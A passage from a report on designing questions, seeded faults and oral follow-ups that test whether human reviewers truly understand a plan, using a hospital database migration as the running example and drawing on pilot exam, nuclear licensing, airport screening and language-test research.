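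A week later the students memorized another 136 questions and took a test on both sets. They still scored 83.2% on the original questions from the first set, and rewording lowered their score on the second set by 2.54 points. Across both tests, five of the twenty students scored below 75% and seven scored above 90%.

Some questions required calculation, such as working out the temperature at one altitude from the temperature at another. Students got many of these right without being taught the formula. Moebus and colleagues thought the students probably wouldn't have done nearly as well with different data, but they didn't test this. Their experiment shows that people can easily memorize questions and that rewording does little to prevent this, but the evidence for using new data comes from the NASA study.

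The NASA test found no difference from rewording, but it was too small to detect a three-point difference reliably, so its result is compatible with the European one. Changing a question's format may matter more than rewording it. Moebus and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which 88% of medical students answered a multiple-choice question correctly after learning it, but only 35% succeeded a day later on a question in another format that required nearly the same knowledge.

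Moebus and colleagues then projected that students' scores would fall to 68% correct with a bank of 1,000 questions and 35% with 10,000. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The projection is weak evidence for publishing a very large bank, because the researchers chose the curve after seeing the results and fitted it to only three data points, and no student had studied more than 272 questions. They acknowledge that many similar curves would fit equally well.

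Their own report happens to contain two. For a bank of $x$ questions, the formula it prints for the projected percentage is

$$y = 70.3\,e^{68.98/(x+194.53)}.$$

At 136 questions this gives 86.6%, exactly what the students scored. At 1,000 it gives 74.5% instead of 68%, and at 10,000 it gives 71% instead of 35%. Whichever version the researchers intended, the data don't show whether a large question bank would lower memorizers' scores almost to guessing or only to just below the pass mark.

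Even a large bank discourages memorizing only if candidates lack the time for it. The European exam had thirteen subjects, which candidates typically took in five or six sittings. Moebus and colleagues thought that a determined candidate might pass by memorizing about two subjects at a time. They recommended at least doubling the bank and limiting the period for taking all the exams, to no more than three months for 10,000 questions. An organization that checks its reviewers continually can't set such a limit, because they can keep memorizing questions for as long as the pool stays in use.

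### What counts as a new question in nuclear licensing

If rewording makes so little difference, an organization needs a stricter standard for what counts as a new question, and nuclear plants have one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators. Since a rule change (NRC, 1999), it has allowed plants to write the licensing exams for their own operators, subject to its standards and approval. A plant can therefore both train the candidates and write their exam, which makes predictable questions an obvious risk.

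Under the NRC's federal rule, *Integrity of examinations and tests* (10 CFR 55.49), any activity compromises an exam if it affected the exam's fair and consistent administration, or would have if nobody had detected it. Intent doesn't matter, so an instructor who unthinkingly uses a live exam question in a practice session can break the rule.

Under the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021), known as NUREG-1021, candidates should not be able to predict or narrow down an exam's content from the plant's examination habits. Staff may explain how exams are built in general, but they may not tell candidates which version of the question bank to study, or even mention that exam B will not overlap with exam A. Candidates who knew about the overlap rule could work out what to skip, even though no question had been revealed.

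Practice exams can also leak content. The NRC accepts several safeguards, such as finishing the practice exam before the plant receives the outline of the real one, having separate teams write the two exams, or having the plant certify that no question appears in both. If candidates have access to the plant's question bank, new and modified questions for an exam must stay out of it until the last candidate has finished.

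The standards also regulate the mix of questions on each exam, with separate instructions for using questions straight from the bank, modified questions and new ones. Without clear labels, a plant could change a few words in an old question and count it as modified.

NRC examiners check the labels. In one review, an examiner found nothing wrong with a question about the reactor's containment but rejected its "modified" label, because neither the answer nor the containment parameters had changed. The question was reclassified as a bank question. The NRC's *Written Examination Review Worksheet* for another exam likewise records that a question was not "significantly modified".

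This way of judging fits the pilot studies well, though the NRC's rules are not evidence that it works. It is also easy to apply to the hospital plan. In the question at the end of the last section, the new database failed at noon on Wednesday, and the reviewer had to name the most recent prescription that staff would find in the old one. Moving the failure to Thursday changes almost nothing, because the answer is still Saturday's prescription. If the new database fails at 18:00 on Saturday instead, both databases are still receiving every prescription, so staff will find one from a few minutes earlier. A reviewer who has memorized "Saturday's, because Monday's is missing" will get this version wrong.

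The hospital needs such variants whenever several reviewers take a check on the same plan, or one reviewer takes it twice, because the questions can leak, as they did in pilot licensing. A short wait before a retake doesn't prevent this, since the European students remembered most of their answers a week later.

### How fast templates become familiar

Reviewers can't memorize answers across different plans in the same way, because answers about the hospital's prescriptions won't help with next month's plan to replace its payroll software. Only the question template carries over from one plan to the next.

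Suppose the pool contains 50 templates and each check uses ten of them, drawn at random. Any particular template then has a 20% chance of appearing in a check and an 80% chance of staying out of it. Its chance of staying out of $n$ checks in a row is $0.8^n$, so the expected share of the pool that a reviewer has seen by then is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{50}\right)^n = 1-0.8^n.$$

This comes to 67% after five checks and 89% after ten. The same percentages apply to the templates in the next check, so after five checks a reviewer will recognize, on average, between six and seven of the next ten. Larger pools give the following shares.

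| Templates in the pool | Seen after 5 checks | Seen after 10 checks | Seen after 20 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 100 | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 200 | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 500 | 10% | 18% | 33% |

Doubling the pool only roughly doubles the time before reviewers reach a given level of familiarity. With 100 templates, a reviewer has seen 67% after ten or eleven checks instead of five. To keep that share below half for 50 checks, the organization would need more than 700 templates.

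These figures are optimistic because reviewers talk to each other. Four colleagues who each take two different checks and then compare notes have together seen 83% of a pool of 50 templates. Some templates may also be near-duplicates. "How is this step undone?" and "What happens if we need to go back?" can be prepared for with the same answer, so a pool of 50 may contain only 30 distinct templates.

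Finally, a sensible organization will ask about undoing a step in almost every check, because plans do lasting damage when a step can't be undone. That means some templates won't be drawn at random. If five essential templates appear every time and the other five come from the remaining 45, a reviewer who has taken one check will recognize, on average, more than half of the next one, compared with a fifth if all ten were drawn at random.

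Recording which templates each reviewer has seen helps a little. If the organization always gives a reviewer unseen templates first, a pool of 50 lasts for five checks without repetition, whereas with random draws about 59% of the fifth check would be familiar. By the sixth check, the reviewer has seen every template, and the record doesn't help against reviewers who share notes.

### Replacing templates

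Since any fixed pool runs out, the organization has to keep writing new templates. In the long run, how fast it writes them matters more than the size of the pool. If it replaces the five oldest of its 50 templates after every check, the familiar share of each check levels off at about 55%, compared with 90% if it replaces only one.

A larger pool doesn't improve these figures. With 100 templates and five replacements per check, the familiar share ends up at 56%. Over time, reviewers can't meet more unfamiliar templates than writers add. If writers add one new template per check, reviewers will on average meet at most one unfamiliar template per check, however many old ones the pool contains.

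Most organizations probably can't write five new templates for every plan. A language model could produce thousands of questions from the existing 50 templates by varying the systems, dates and failures, but reviewers could still prepare for them because there would still be only 50 kinds of question.

New templates also raise the same problem as Casner and colleagues' new questions. If scores fall when a template appears, the reviewers may have been relying on rehearsed answers, or the template may just be hard. The organization can first try the template on a few people who certainly understand the plan, such as the engineers who run both databases. If they struggle too, the template would cause false fails.

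### When it matters that a template is known

Some question templates lose more value than others once reviewers know them. "How is this step undone?" becomes useless, because the stock answer about returning to the fallback fits almost any plan.

A reviewer may know in advance that the check will ask, "If the new system fails at this moment, which is the most recent record that staff will find in the old one?" The reviewer then knows what to look for in the plan but not the answer, which depends on when the two systems overlap and which of them receives new records. A reviewer who prepares by working out the timeline of every plan has learned something useful.

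The people who run the check can therefore test each question template by writing a stock answer without looking at any plan, then filling in the names from one. If that answer would pass, the template works only while reviewers don't expect it, but other templates can leak with little harm. On the ten-question check described earlier, rehearsal that raises a reviewer's chance of answering each question correctly from 40% to 60% makes a false pass about seven times as likely.

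The FAA's change to its calculation problems in 2003 followed the same logic. The agency went on publishing examples of each type because knowing the type was harmless as long as the data were new. The comparison with pilots is limited, though, because the NASA pilots had prepared for problems with fixed answers. Their scores on new data show what happens when that preparation fails, but nobody seems to have measured how people do after practising on the templates themselves, as reviewers will.

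### Secrecy or a public pool

An organization can keep the templates secret, or it can publish so many that memorizing them is not worth the trouble.

Publishing the questions gives every reviewer the same chance to prepare, whether or not they have a friend who took the check last week. It also lets people outside the team find mistakes. Secret questions prevent this, which was another of Philipson's objections to them. The FAA partly makes up for the loss of outside review by letting candidates comment on questions during the test and by reviewing questions whose statistics look wrong. A small organization can collect comments just as easily, but it will have few statistics.

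But a pool of templates can hardly be large enough that publishing it would deter memorizing. The European students learned 136 questions with their answers in about three and a half hours, so reviewers could learn 50 or 100 templates in an afternoon. Even a pool ten times as large might not be safe, because the European projection is so unreliable, and few organizations could write a thousand distinct ways of asking about a plan.

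Keeping the templates secret works for a while, but each check reveals ten more to reviewers, who have good reason to remember them. A reviewer in a large department will soon hear about most of the templates from colleagues, while one who works alone won't, so their scores aren't comparable.

The hospital would do better to decide template by template which to publish. It can publish the templates that still work when reviewers know them, each with a worked example from an old plan, and tell reviewers to practise on them. It should keep the others secret, use them sparingly and retire them early, since each loses most of its value once reviewers expect it. In either case, the hospital has to keep the specific questions on a plan secret until the last reviewer has taken the check, including any retakes. When it adds a new kind of question, it can announce the subject a few weeks ahead, as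 the FAA does, without showing the question. Reviewers who read their plans carefully will then have less reason to feel unfairly surprised, and the hospital will have a better answer when someone asks it to bring back the old questions.

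## Writing questions that require working through the plan

A question is hard to prepare for when its answer depends on how the parts of the particular plan interact and is not stated in the plan or its summary. "What is the fallback?" meets neither condition, because a reviewer can find the word in the plan and copy the sentence around it. A better question is "A fault at 10:00 on Sunday forces a return to the old database. Which prescriptions are missing?" The plan does not give the answer, so the reviewer has to trace where each prescription went to find that the ones entered between 02:00 and 10:00 are missing.

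An author can check a draft question by trying to answer it from one sentence of the plan or its summary at a time. If any one sentence is enough, the question only tests whether the reviewer can find that sentence. For example, if the planner adds a line to the summary about re-entering any prescriptions made after the switch, the reviewer can answer the question about 10:00 by copying that line. It's safer to write the questions after the planner has finished the summary.

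### Predicting the state at a given moment

To write this type of question, the writer draws a timeline of every moment when something starts, stops or changes. The writer then picks a moment between two of these, supposes that something fails then, and asks what staff will find. Before settling on a moment, it helps to work out the answer for a few others and for slightly different plans.

| Return to the old database | Plan as written | Both databases receive prescriptions for a day after the switch | Overlap starts a day earlier and still ends at the switch |
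| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 on Sunday | Missing: 02:00 to 10:00 on Sunday | None missing | Missing: 02:00 to 10:00 on Sunday |
| Noon on Wednesday | Missing: everything since 02:00 on Sunday | Missing: everything since 02:00 on Monday | Missing: everything since 02:00 on Sunday |
| Five weeks later | No fallback left | No fallback left | No fallback left |

The first two rows make better questions than the last, because a reviewer who has a different plan in mind can get them wrong. The question about the fifth week mostly tests whether the reviewer remembers the 30 days.

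Reviewers can still learn a rule. After seeing this question twice, they may know that the answer is "everything since the switch" and only need to look up the time of the switch. Because the rule gives the right answer for the hospital plan, an author should ask a different question if reviewers may know the rule.

One example is "A doctor prescribed a drug on Saturday and cancelled it at 09:00 on Sunday. Staff return to the old database at 10:00. What will they see?" Staff will see the prescription listed as current, because the cancellation reached only the new database. The rule about missing prescriptions doesn't help, because this one isn't missing. This may also be the more dangerous error, because a nurse could give the patient a drug that the doctor has stopped.

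### A scoring guide

The author should write the scoring guide before anyone answers. This one is for the question "A fault at 10:00 on Sunday forces a return to the old database. Which prescriptions are missing, and why?"

| Answer | Points | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full: "Everything entered from 02:00 to 10:00 on Sunday. It went only into the new database." | 2 | Gives the right period and the cause |
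| Partial: "Sunday's prescriptions, because the old database stopped getting new ones." | 1 | Gives the cause, but includes the two hours before the switch |
| Rehearsed: "Some recent data may be lost, but the old database is available for 30 days as a fallback, so the risk is limited. Staff should check the records after going back." | 0 | Fits almost any migration and doesn't identify the missing prescriptions |

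The rehearsed answer is the longest and sounds the most professional, so a scorer without a guide might well give it a point. Everything in it up to the word "fallback" is true, so the guide should give no credit for true statements that don't answer the question. It should also give full marks to "02:00–10:00, never copied to old DB", which is how a tired engineer or someone writing in a second language might answer.

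The guide also has to allow for good answers that its author didn't expect. A reviewer might point out that staff could recover the eight hours of prescriptions from the new database if the fault hasn't destroyed it. That answer deserves full marks if the reviewer also names the right eight hours. In person, a follow-up question can settle what a vague answer means, but on a written check the scorer has only the guide.

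### Changing one condition

Another type changes one condition in a question about the state at some moment. "Suppose both databases keep receiving prescriptions until 02:00 on Monday. Which prescriptions are missing after the fault at 10:00 on Sunday?" With this change, no prescriptions are missing.

Some changes should have no effect on the answer, because otherwise reviewers will learn to expect one. Suppose the overlap lasts 72 hours because it begins on Thursday. The same eight hours of prescriptions would be missing, because the overlap still ends at the switch. A reviewer who has learned that a longer overlap is safer will get the first question right and this one wrong. Keeping the old database for 60 days instead of 30 wouldn't bring back Sunday morning's prescriptions either.

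The scorer should require reviewers to give the missing hours, not just "yes, it changes". A reviewer who guesses whether the answer changes will be right half the time and will get both questions of a pair right a quarter of the time.

A weakness of this type is that the question itself points to the part of the plan that matters. A reviewer who has never thought about the overlap learns from the question that it's worth thinking about. This may partly explain why, in the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who had relied on an agent did not clearly do worse on questions about changes to their code. The question writer can reduce this problem by asking the reviewer to commit to an answer about the original plan before showing the altered condition.

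### Finding a seeded fault

Seeded faults avoid that problem, because the reviewer has to find the relevant part without being told where it is. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss a similar test for the people who must oversee high-risk AI systems under the European AI Act. This empirical test could measure whether an overseer notices erroneous outputs and intervenes, rather than recording on a checklist that the overseer has had training. Langer and colleagues offer no data, and they warn that such tests take a lot of resources and that results from one context may not apply in another.

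The hospital plan already has a real fault, so the author first has to repair it. In the repaired version, every new prescription goes into both databases until seven days after the switch, and then the old database becomes read-only. To seed a fault, the author moves the read-only step back to 02:00 on Sunday. Each step still looks sensible on its own, but a read-only database can't accept new prescriptions, so the original fault is back.

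The reviewer gets one point for identifying the two conflicting steps, one for saying what the hospital would lose, and one for a repair that works. "Data might be lost if we go back" gets no points, because a reviewer could write it about any plan. Some copies should contain no seeded fault, and reviewers should lose points for false alarms, or they will object to everything. If a reviewer finds a real fault that the author missed, it should get full credit, and somebody should fix the plan.

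A copy of the plan seeded with a fault must never reach the people or systems that carry out the plan. After the check, the reviewer should receive the clean version and review it again, since someone who has found one fault may stop looking for others.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airport security has used planted faults for decades. Threat image projection software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted it. If it did, the screener has to examine the bag again with the inserted image removed.

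Screeners seem to learn the planted images. The University at Buffalo's news release *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) reports that in British aviation security, detection improved steadily while the same test images were repeated, then dropped sharply when new ones replaced them. The psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in the laboratory, with abstract shapes and with images of knives, guns and scissors. The release gives no figures for the drops. It recommends that test images essentially never repeat, and credits the US screening agency with enlarging its image libraries in response.

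McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, asked sixteen young adults to search X-ray images of bags for knives, with 300 images in each session. The knives came from one set of four in the first four sessions and from another set in the fifth. The participants found 71% of the knives in the first session, 80% in the fourth and 76% in the fifth. False alarms hardly changed, so people weren't just stopping more bags. About half of the nine-point gain carried over to unfamiliar knives, so practice had taught a general skill as well as the look of four particular knives. Professional screeners may see the same library for years, so they have much more opportunity to memorize it.

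The largest set of data comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The share that screeners detected went up, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images.

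They also compared these scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding an item, which would raise a 79% detection rate to about 85%. But screeners did better on planted images than in the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against reading a 90% score as a 90% chance of catching a real threat.

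Another possible reason for the gap, besides familiarity, is that many planted images look planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the image had visible flaws or because nobody would hide a weapon that way, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items projected among loose objects in a tray and only 8% for those projected into baggage.

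Seeded faults can look planted in the same way. An editor's sentence may stand out in a plan that an AI system wrote, or a changed date may no longer match the one in the summary. Using mistakes that the planner has actually made helps avoid this. The author can also have a language model rewrite the whole plan after adding the fault, to make the style uniform, but must check that the model hasn't corrected the fault.

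### How many seeded faults it takes to judge one reviewer

Airports can use planted images to compare individual screeners because each screener sees so many. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, each screener saw an average of 345 every six months. They found that about 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. When a score has consequences for the screener, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

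A standard formula, which fitted the airport data well, gives the reliability of a test that is $k$ times as long as one with reliability $r$:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With ten seeded faults instead of 100, $k$ is 0.1 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.19, so roughly four-fifths of the variation between reviewers would be chance. The reliability figure is only a rough guide, because a seeded fault may reveal more about a reviewer, who has to explain it, than an X-ray image does. Still, a reviewer who sees one seeded plan a month won't produce enough results in a year to be judged on them alone.

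The results become more useful when an organization pools them. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, advised aggregating data and using a large image library that represents what screeners need to find. A hospital could combine a year's results from all its reviewers to see which kinds of fault they tend to miss. It should stop using faults that nearly everyone finds. At the European airport, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, probably because most screeners were nearing the maximum score. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average approaches 90%.

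### Comparing two versions of the plan

For the fourth type, the reviewer receives two versions of the plan that differ in one consequential detail. Version A is the hospital plan as written. In version B, the 48-hour overlap runs a day later, from 02:00 on Saturday to 02:00 on Monday, but the switch still happens at 02:00 on Sunday. In both versions, the hospital copies the existing records when the overlap begins. The reviewer is then asked, "Describe a failure that would leave the hospital with different records under the two versions, and say how the records would differ."

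The fault at 10:00 on Sunday is one such failure. Version A loses eight hours of prescriptions and version B loses none. A strong reviewer might add that version B gives the hospital only one day instead of two to try the new database with live prescriptions before depending on it.

Reviewers could answer a badly made comparison just by spotting the difference, which software can do in a second. The author should therefore also change several things that don't matter, such as the order of two independent steps or the wording of a notice to staff. Reviewers should get points for describing the consequence, and none for only reporting that the dates differ.

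Asking which version is safer invites guessing, and reviewers may learn to pick whichever sounds more cautious, so the more cautious-sounding version should sometimes be the worse one. For example, a version with a 72-hour overlap that ends at the switch sounds safer than version B but, unlike version B, loses prescriptions after the Sunday fault.

### Whether written answers are worth the trouble

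All four types work with written answers, and the first also works as multiple choice. Research on school and university tests gives only limited support to the idea that written answers measure understanding better. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) tested 199 eighth-graders on the same content in different formats. The formats seemed to measure the same thing in mathematics, and there was weak evidence of a difference in verbal comprehension. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), writing about international school tests, note that open questions are not necessarily better for testing understanding and application, and that their scoring costs more to develop.

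*Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?*, a study of introductory economics classes, is more favorable to written questions. It found that students whose written scores were higher than their multiple-choice scores predicted also tended to do better on a later exam in the same course, and in other courses. The written answers therefore contained extra information about the students, though some of it may have been about how well they write, which helps in most courses.

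A question's content probably matters more than its format. The NASA pilots scored lower on new questions than on familiar ones, although both kinds were multiple choice. McCarley's participants lost part of their gain when the knives changed. Both results suggest that unfamiliar cases reveal weaknesses that practised ones do not, but neither shows that a reviewer who can trace prescriptions through two databases will make better decisions about plans.

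A reasonable compromise is to use multiple choice for questions with a definite answer, such as a time or a list of records, and to ask for one or two written explanations about the parts of the plan that could do the most harm.

### What these questions cost

Good questions take time to write, test and score. Suppose an author needs an hour for each of four questions, two engineers spend half an hour each trying them out, and two scorers spend fifteen minutes each on every reviewer's answers. With three reviewers, the total is six and a half hours. That much work is reasonable for a plan that moves every prescription in a hospital, but far too much for one that renames a folder.

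Scorers will also disagree. If two scorers each independently misjudge one answer in ten, and an answer can only be right or wrong, they will disagree on 18% of answers. On a check with four written answers, they will disagree on at least one answer in 55% of cases. Asking for definite facts, such as "from what time to what time?", makes disagreement less likely. The organization needs to decide in advance who settles disagreements, or the most senior scorer will end up doing it.

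Harder questions can also cause more false fails. Trained screeners missed about a fifth of the items in the covert tests, so competent reviewers will presumably miss some seeded faults too. If they find each fault 80% of the time, a check that depends on a single fault fails one in five of them. If the check has two faults and reviewers pass by finding either, only 4% of competent reviewers fail, but a weak reviewer who finds each fault 30% of the time now passes 51% of the time. A seeded fault should therefore count toward the score but not decide it alone. Letting reviewers keep the plan open prevents false fails caused by forgetting.

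Finally, reviewers learn to recognize each new type of question after enough checks. This does little harm if they only learn to look for pairs of steps that conflict, but it becomes a problem when they learn which part of the plan the questions usually cover. If every seeded fault at the hospital concerns the fallback, reviewers will study the fallback and skim the rest. To prevent this, the next seeded fault might concern who can still open the old database during those 30 days.

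## Questioning reviewers in person to expose rehearsed answers

Questioning reviewers in person allows the questioner to follow up when an answer is vague or suspiciously smooth. With a written check, the scorer can only guess what the reviewer would have said next.

### Memorized frames with gaps

A rehearsed answer is usually a memorized template with a few details filled in. A reviewer at the hospital might reuse this one in each check: "The main risk at this stage is X. The plan deals with it through Y, which stays available for Z, so the remaining risk is acceptable." With "data loss", "the old database" and "30 days" as X, Y and Z, it answers a question about the prescriptions. For next month's payroll plan, the reviewer would need to replace only those three phrases, and could probably find the new ones in the plan's summary.

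The best evidence on such frames comes from English exams. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how test-takers use them in the Pearson Test of English, where a score can affect someone's job, studies or right to live in a country. Memorizing complete essays is impractical when a test has a large pool of questions, but a template with gaps fits many of them. One template that the researchers found online has more than 200 words and only four gaps.

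Raters often miss templates. They tend to give the writer the benefit of the doubt the first time they see one, and recognize it only after reading nearly the same sentences several times. When raters judged 4,000 responses twice for signs of a template, the two judgments matched in 77% of cases, compared with about 59% expected by chance. A hospital questioner who hears three reviewers a month will probably take a long time to recognize a template.

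Samant and colleagues built software that discounts phrases matching a known template or repeating the question, and measures how much text remains. Raters had marked 55 of its 106 test responses as heavily templated. The software flagged 32 of those and none of the others. Someone scoring a reviewer's answer can do the same by hand, crossing out whatever would fit any plan and whatever the reviewer could have copied from the plan under review, which leaves nothing of the answer about data loss.

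The software's detection rates rose with each new version and then fell as test-takers switched to other templates. But more online advice videos also began warning that a template alone would not earn a high score, and that candidates had to address the question in correct English.

It is less clear how much templates raise scores. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues used software to search more than 200,000 essays from the GRE, a US graduate admission test, for "shell language", ready-made text of this kind (*Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, 2013). Raters then rescored a selection of the essays. The original scores were too lenient, but the researchers found no evidence that shell language had affected them. Human raters may notice when a template has little content in it. *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a tutor's blog post on TOEFL Resources, quotes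 a report in which GRE raters described three-paragraph essays full of shell text and words from the question, but short of ideas. Templates may work better where software does most of the scoring, as it does at Pearson.

Pearson has since added human scoring and new tasks. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Score Guide* (2024), people always reviewed the content of answers in two types of task. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* lists seven of 22 question types in which both people and AI score the content. From August 7, 2025, candidates also have to respond to a situation and summarize a group discussion (Pearson, 2025). They can memorize a template for a summary, but not what the speakers will say. The announcement gives no figures on whether templates now succeed less often.

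### From an open question to the evidence

Oral questioning goes further, because the next question depends on what the reviewer has just said. The questioner can follow four steps:

1. Ask an open question about a consequence, such as "What happens if the new database fails at noon on Wednesday?" The question shouldn't hint at where the problem lies.
2. Build a follow-up from the answer. An easy way is to take a term the reviewer used and ask what it means for a particular person at a particular moment.
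3. Change one condition and ask what would be different.
4. Ask which part of the plan supports the answer. Someone who is relying on general experience of migrations will have trouble finding it.

Suppose the questioner starts by asking about the failure on Wednesday. The reviewer says, "We'd go back to the old database. It stays available as a read-only fallback for 30 days, so we're well covered." The facts about the fallback are correct, and a scorer with a list of key terms could tick three.

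The questioner asks about one of those terms. "You said it's read-only. Ten minutes after you go back, a doctor wants to prescribe an antibiotic. What does she do?" The reviewer replies that she enters it in the old database, as she did before the switch. But nobody can enter anything in a read-only database. The reviewer has repeated the term without thinking about what it would mean on the wards.

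The questioner then moves the failure to 20:00 on Saturday and asks whether the hospital would be better or worse off. "About the same," says the reviewer, "because the fallback covers both." But the hospital would lose no prescriptions on Saturday, because the old database would still be receiving all of them, whereas on Wednesday it would lose more than three days' worth. The questioner asks where the plan says the fallback covers Tuesday's prescriptions, and the reviewer scrolls for a while and finds only the line about 30 days.

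Another reviewer might answer the opening question like this: "Back to the old one, I suppose. No, wait, that stopped getting prescriptions on Sunday. So those are gone, and the wards are on paper until someone unlocks it." This answer is much less polished, but the reviewer understands the plan.

Questioners can easily give the answer away. If the questioner asks, "But isn't the old database read-only?", a reviewer who says "Yes, exactly" has not shown that they knew this. Under a useful rule in Challen and Zilles's *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), students get full credit for a point they make after a general prompt such as "Can you say more?", partial credit if they needed a specific question, and none for repeating what the examiner supplied.

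Little direct evidence shows that follow-up questions expose rehearsed answers. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, report that many of their students at New York University submitted thoughtful project work but could not explain a single decision when questioned in class. They argue that a scripted answer fails within one or two follow-ups, but they didn't test this. A proper test would put the same questions to people who had only rehearsed and people who understood, and check whether questioners could tell them apart. The student pilots' lower scores on changed questions suggest that questioners often could.

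### The comprehension audit

Bodkin and colleagues designed their comprehension audits for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The auditors spend time inside a company learning how its systems work. Then they choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study its code and records without telling the people responsible.

Those people learn of the audit only when the auditors are ready to schedule the meeting, and the meeting must take place before they have time to fill gaps in their understanding. Bodkin and colleagues don't say how many days that allows. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

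The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. The auditors bring a list of topics and may depart from it whenever an answer suggests a gap, which Bodkin and colleagues consider important for catching rehearsed answers. The auditors also restate each answer to confirm they understood it. Knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone present can answer for each important aspect. Contributors don't have to explain what nobody in the field knows, such as why a model behaves as it does.

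A team passes if its understanding is adequate throughout and fails if it has even one critical gap. If it has a gap in something less important, it passes conditionally and must close the gap by a deadline. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything. The team can appeal, but the appeal should rest mainly on the original meeting, because a new one would give people more time to study.

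An invented example, which Bodkin and colleagues drafted with an AI system, shows why auditors need to keep asking questions. A team has built software that runs experiments and automatically promotes the model with the best combined score. The team lead describes it well and explains why the team chose a combined score. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead says that the software excludes it. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague who checks the code finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails.

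In a second invented case, an engineer admits not knowing which of three causes produced an odd test result, and explains why it seemed safe to leave the question open. The reasoning is flawed, but the engineer passes because the audit tests understanding, not judgment. A questioner at the hospital should likewise pass a reviewer who knows that going back loses prescriptions and thinks the risk is worth taking. Somebody else may still need to argue with that reviewer about the plan.

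The audit is supposed to establish what people understood when they made or approved the contribution. Auditors therefore look for evidence of that understanding in decision records and documentation, and contributors must say if they learned something only later. This disclosure rule will be hard to enforce, because someone who studies for two days after the notice and doesn't say so may give the same answers as someone who understood all along. The records may not show what the person understood either, since an AI system may have written them.

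Bodkin and colleagues expect the objection that people will cram or get answers from an AI system, and point to three safeguards. A failure must not lead to disciplinary action or count against anyone in a performance review, so individuals have less reason to cheat. Short notice and an agenda prepared in advance make cramming difficult. The auditors also forbid AI-generated answers and can fail a team they suspect of cheating.

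The protection for individuals is sensible but incomplete, because a failed audit still stops a release that the whole team may be waiting for. Short notice probably helps more. Someone facing an audit doesn't know what the auditors will ask, so they have to study the whole contribution to prepare, unlike the European students who learned 136 exam questions in an afternoon with the answers available.

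All of this remains untested. For a first pilot, Bodkin and colleagues suggest about 22 audits over three months, with two full-time auditors. If one contribution in ten would fail an audit, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of catching at least one. The pilot would take an estimated 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting onboarding.

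A hospital that questions reviewers before they approve a plan wants them to study it, so it can announce the time well in advance and keep only the questions secret. But if each reviewer's approval counts separately, the hospital can't let a team divide the knowledge among its members. The rule against punishing individuals and the freedom to depart from the agenda are worth keeping.

### Oral examinations conducted by AI

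AI systems can question people at a small fraction of that cost. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) proposes an AI examiner that reads a student's work and bases each question on the last reply. Two American universities have tried something similar. At New York University, a voice system conducted a final exam on each student's project and a case from the course. At the University of Illinois, students had a typed conversation that didn't count toward their grades.

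| | Ipeirotis and Rizakos | Challen and Zilles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 36 in the first group, 37 in the second | 11, who made 41 attempts |
| Cost per exam | $0.29 and $0.96 for grading; about $3.40 for half an hour with voice at the normal rate | $0.27 (median) |
| Agreement | Three models gave identical scores 29% and 49% of the time at first, then 74% and 86% after reading each other's assessments | The live grade matched a later AI grade 35% of the time |

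For comparison, Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would cost about $750 for 36 students, or $21 per student. Writing the exam took another four to eight hours.

The high agreement in New York is weak evidence that the grades were right. After the models read each other's reasons, they may have converged on a good argument or merely a persuasive one, so the first round better measures independent agreement. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first group. The instructor's scores were closest to the most lenient model's until the instructor saw the evidence behind the stricter scores and conceded most of the points. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call this comparison informal and don't claim that their grades are as valid as those of a well-run human exam.

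At Illinois, the AI examiner gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, while a different model that read the finished transcripts gave it to two. The live grading had apparently given students too much credit for points that detailed questions had prompted. The choice of model wasn't the main reason for the gap, because when the examiner's own model reread the whole conversations, its grades also differed from the live ones about two-thirds of the time.

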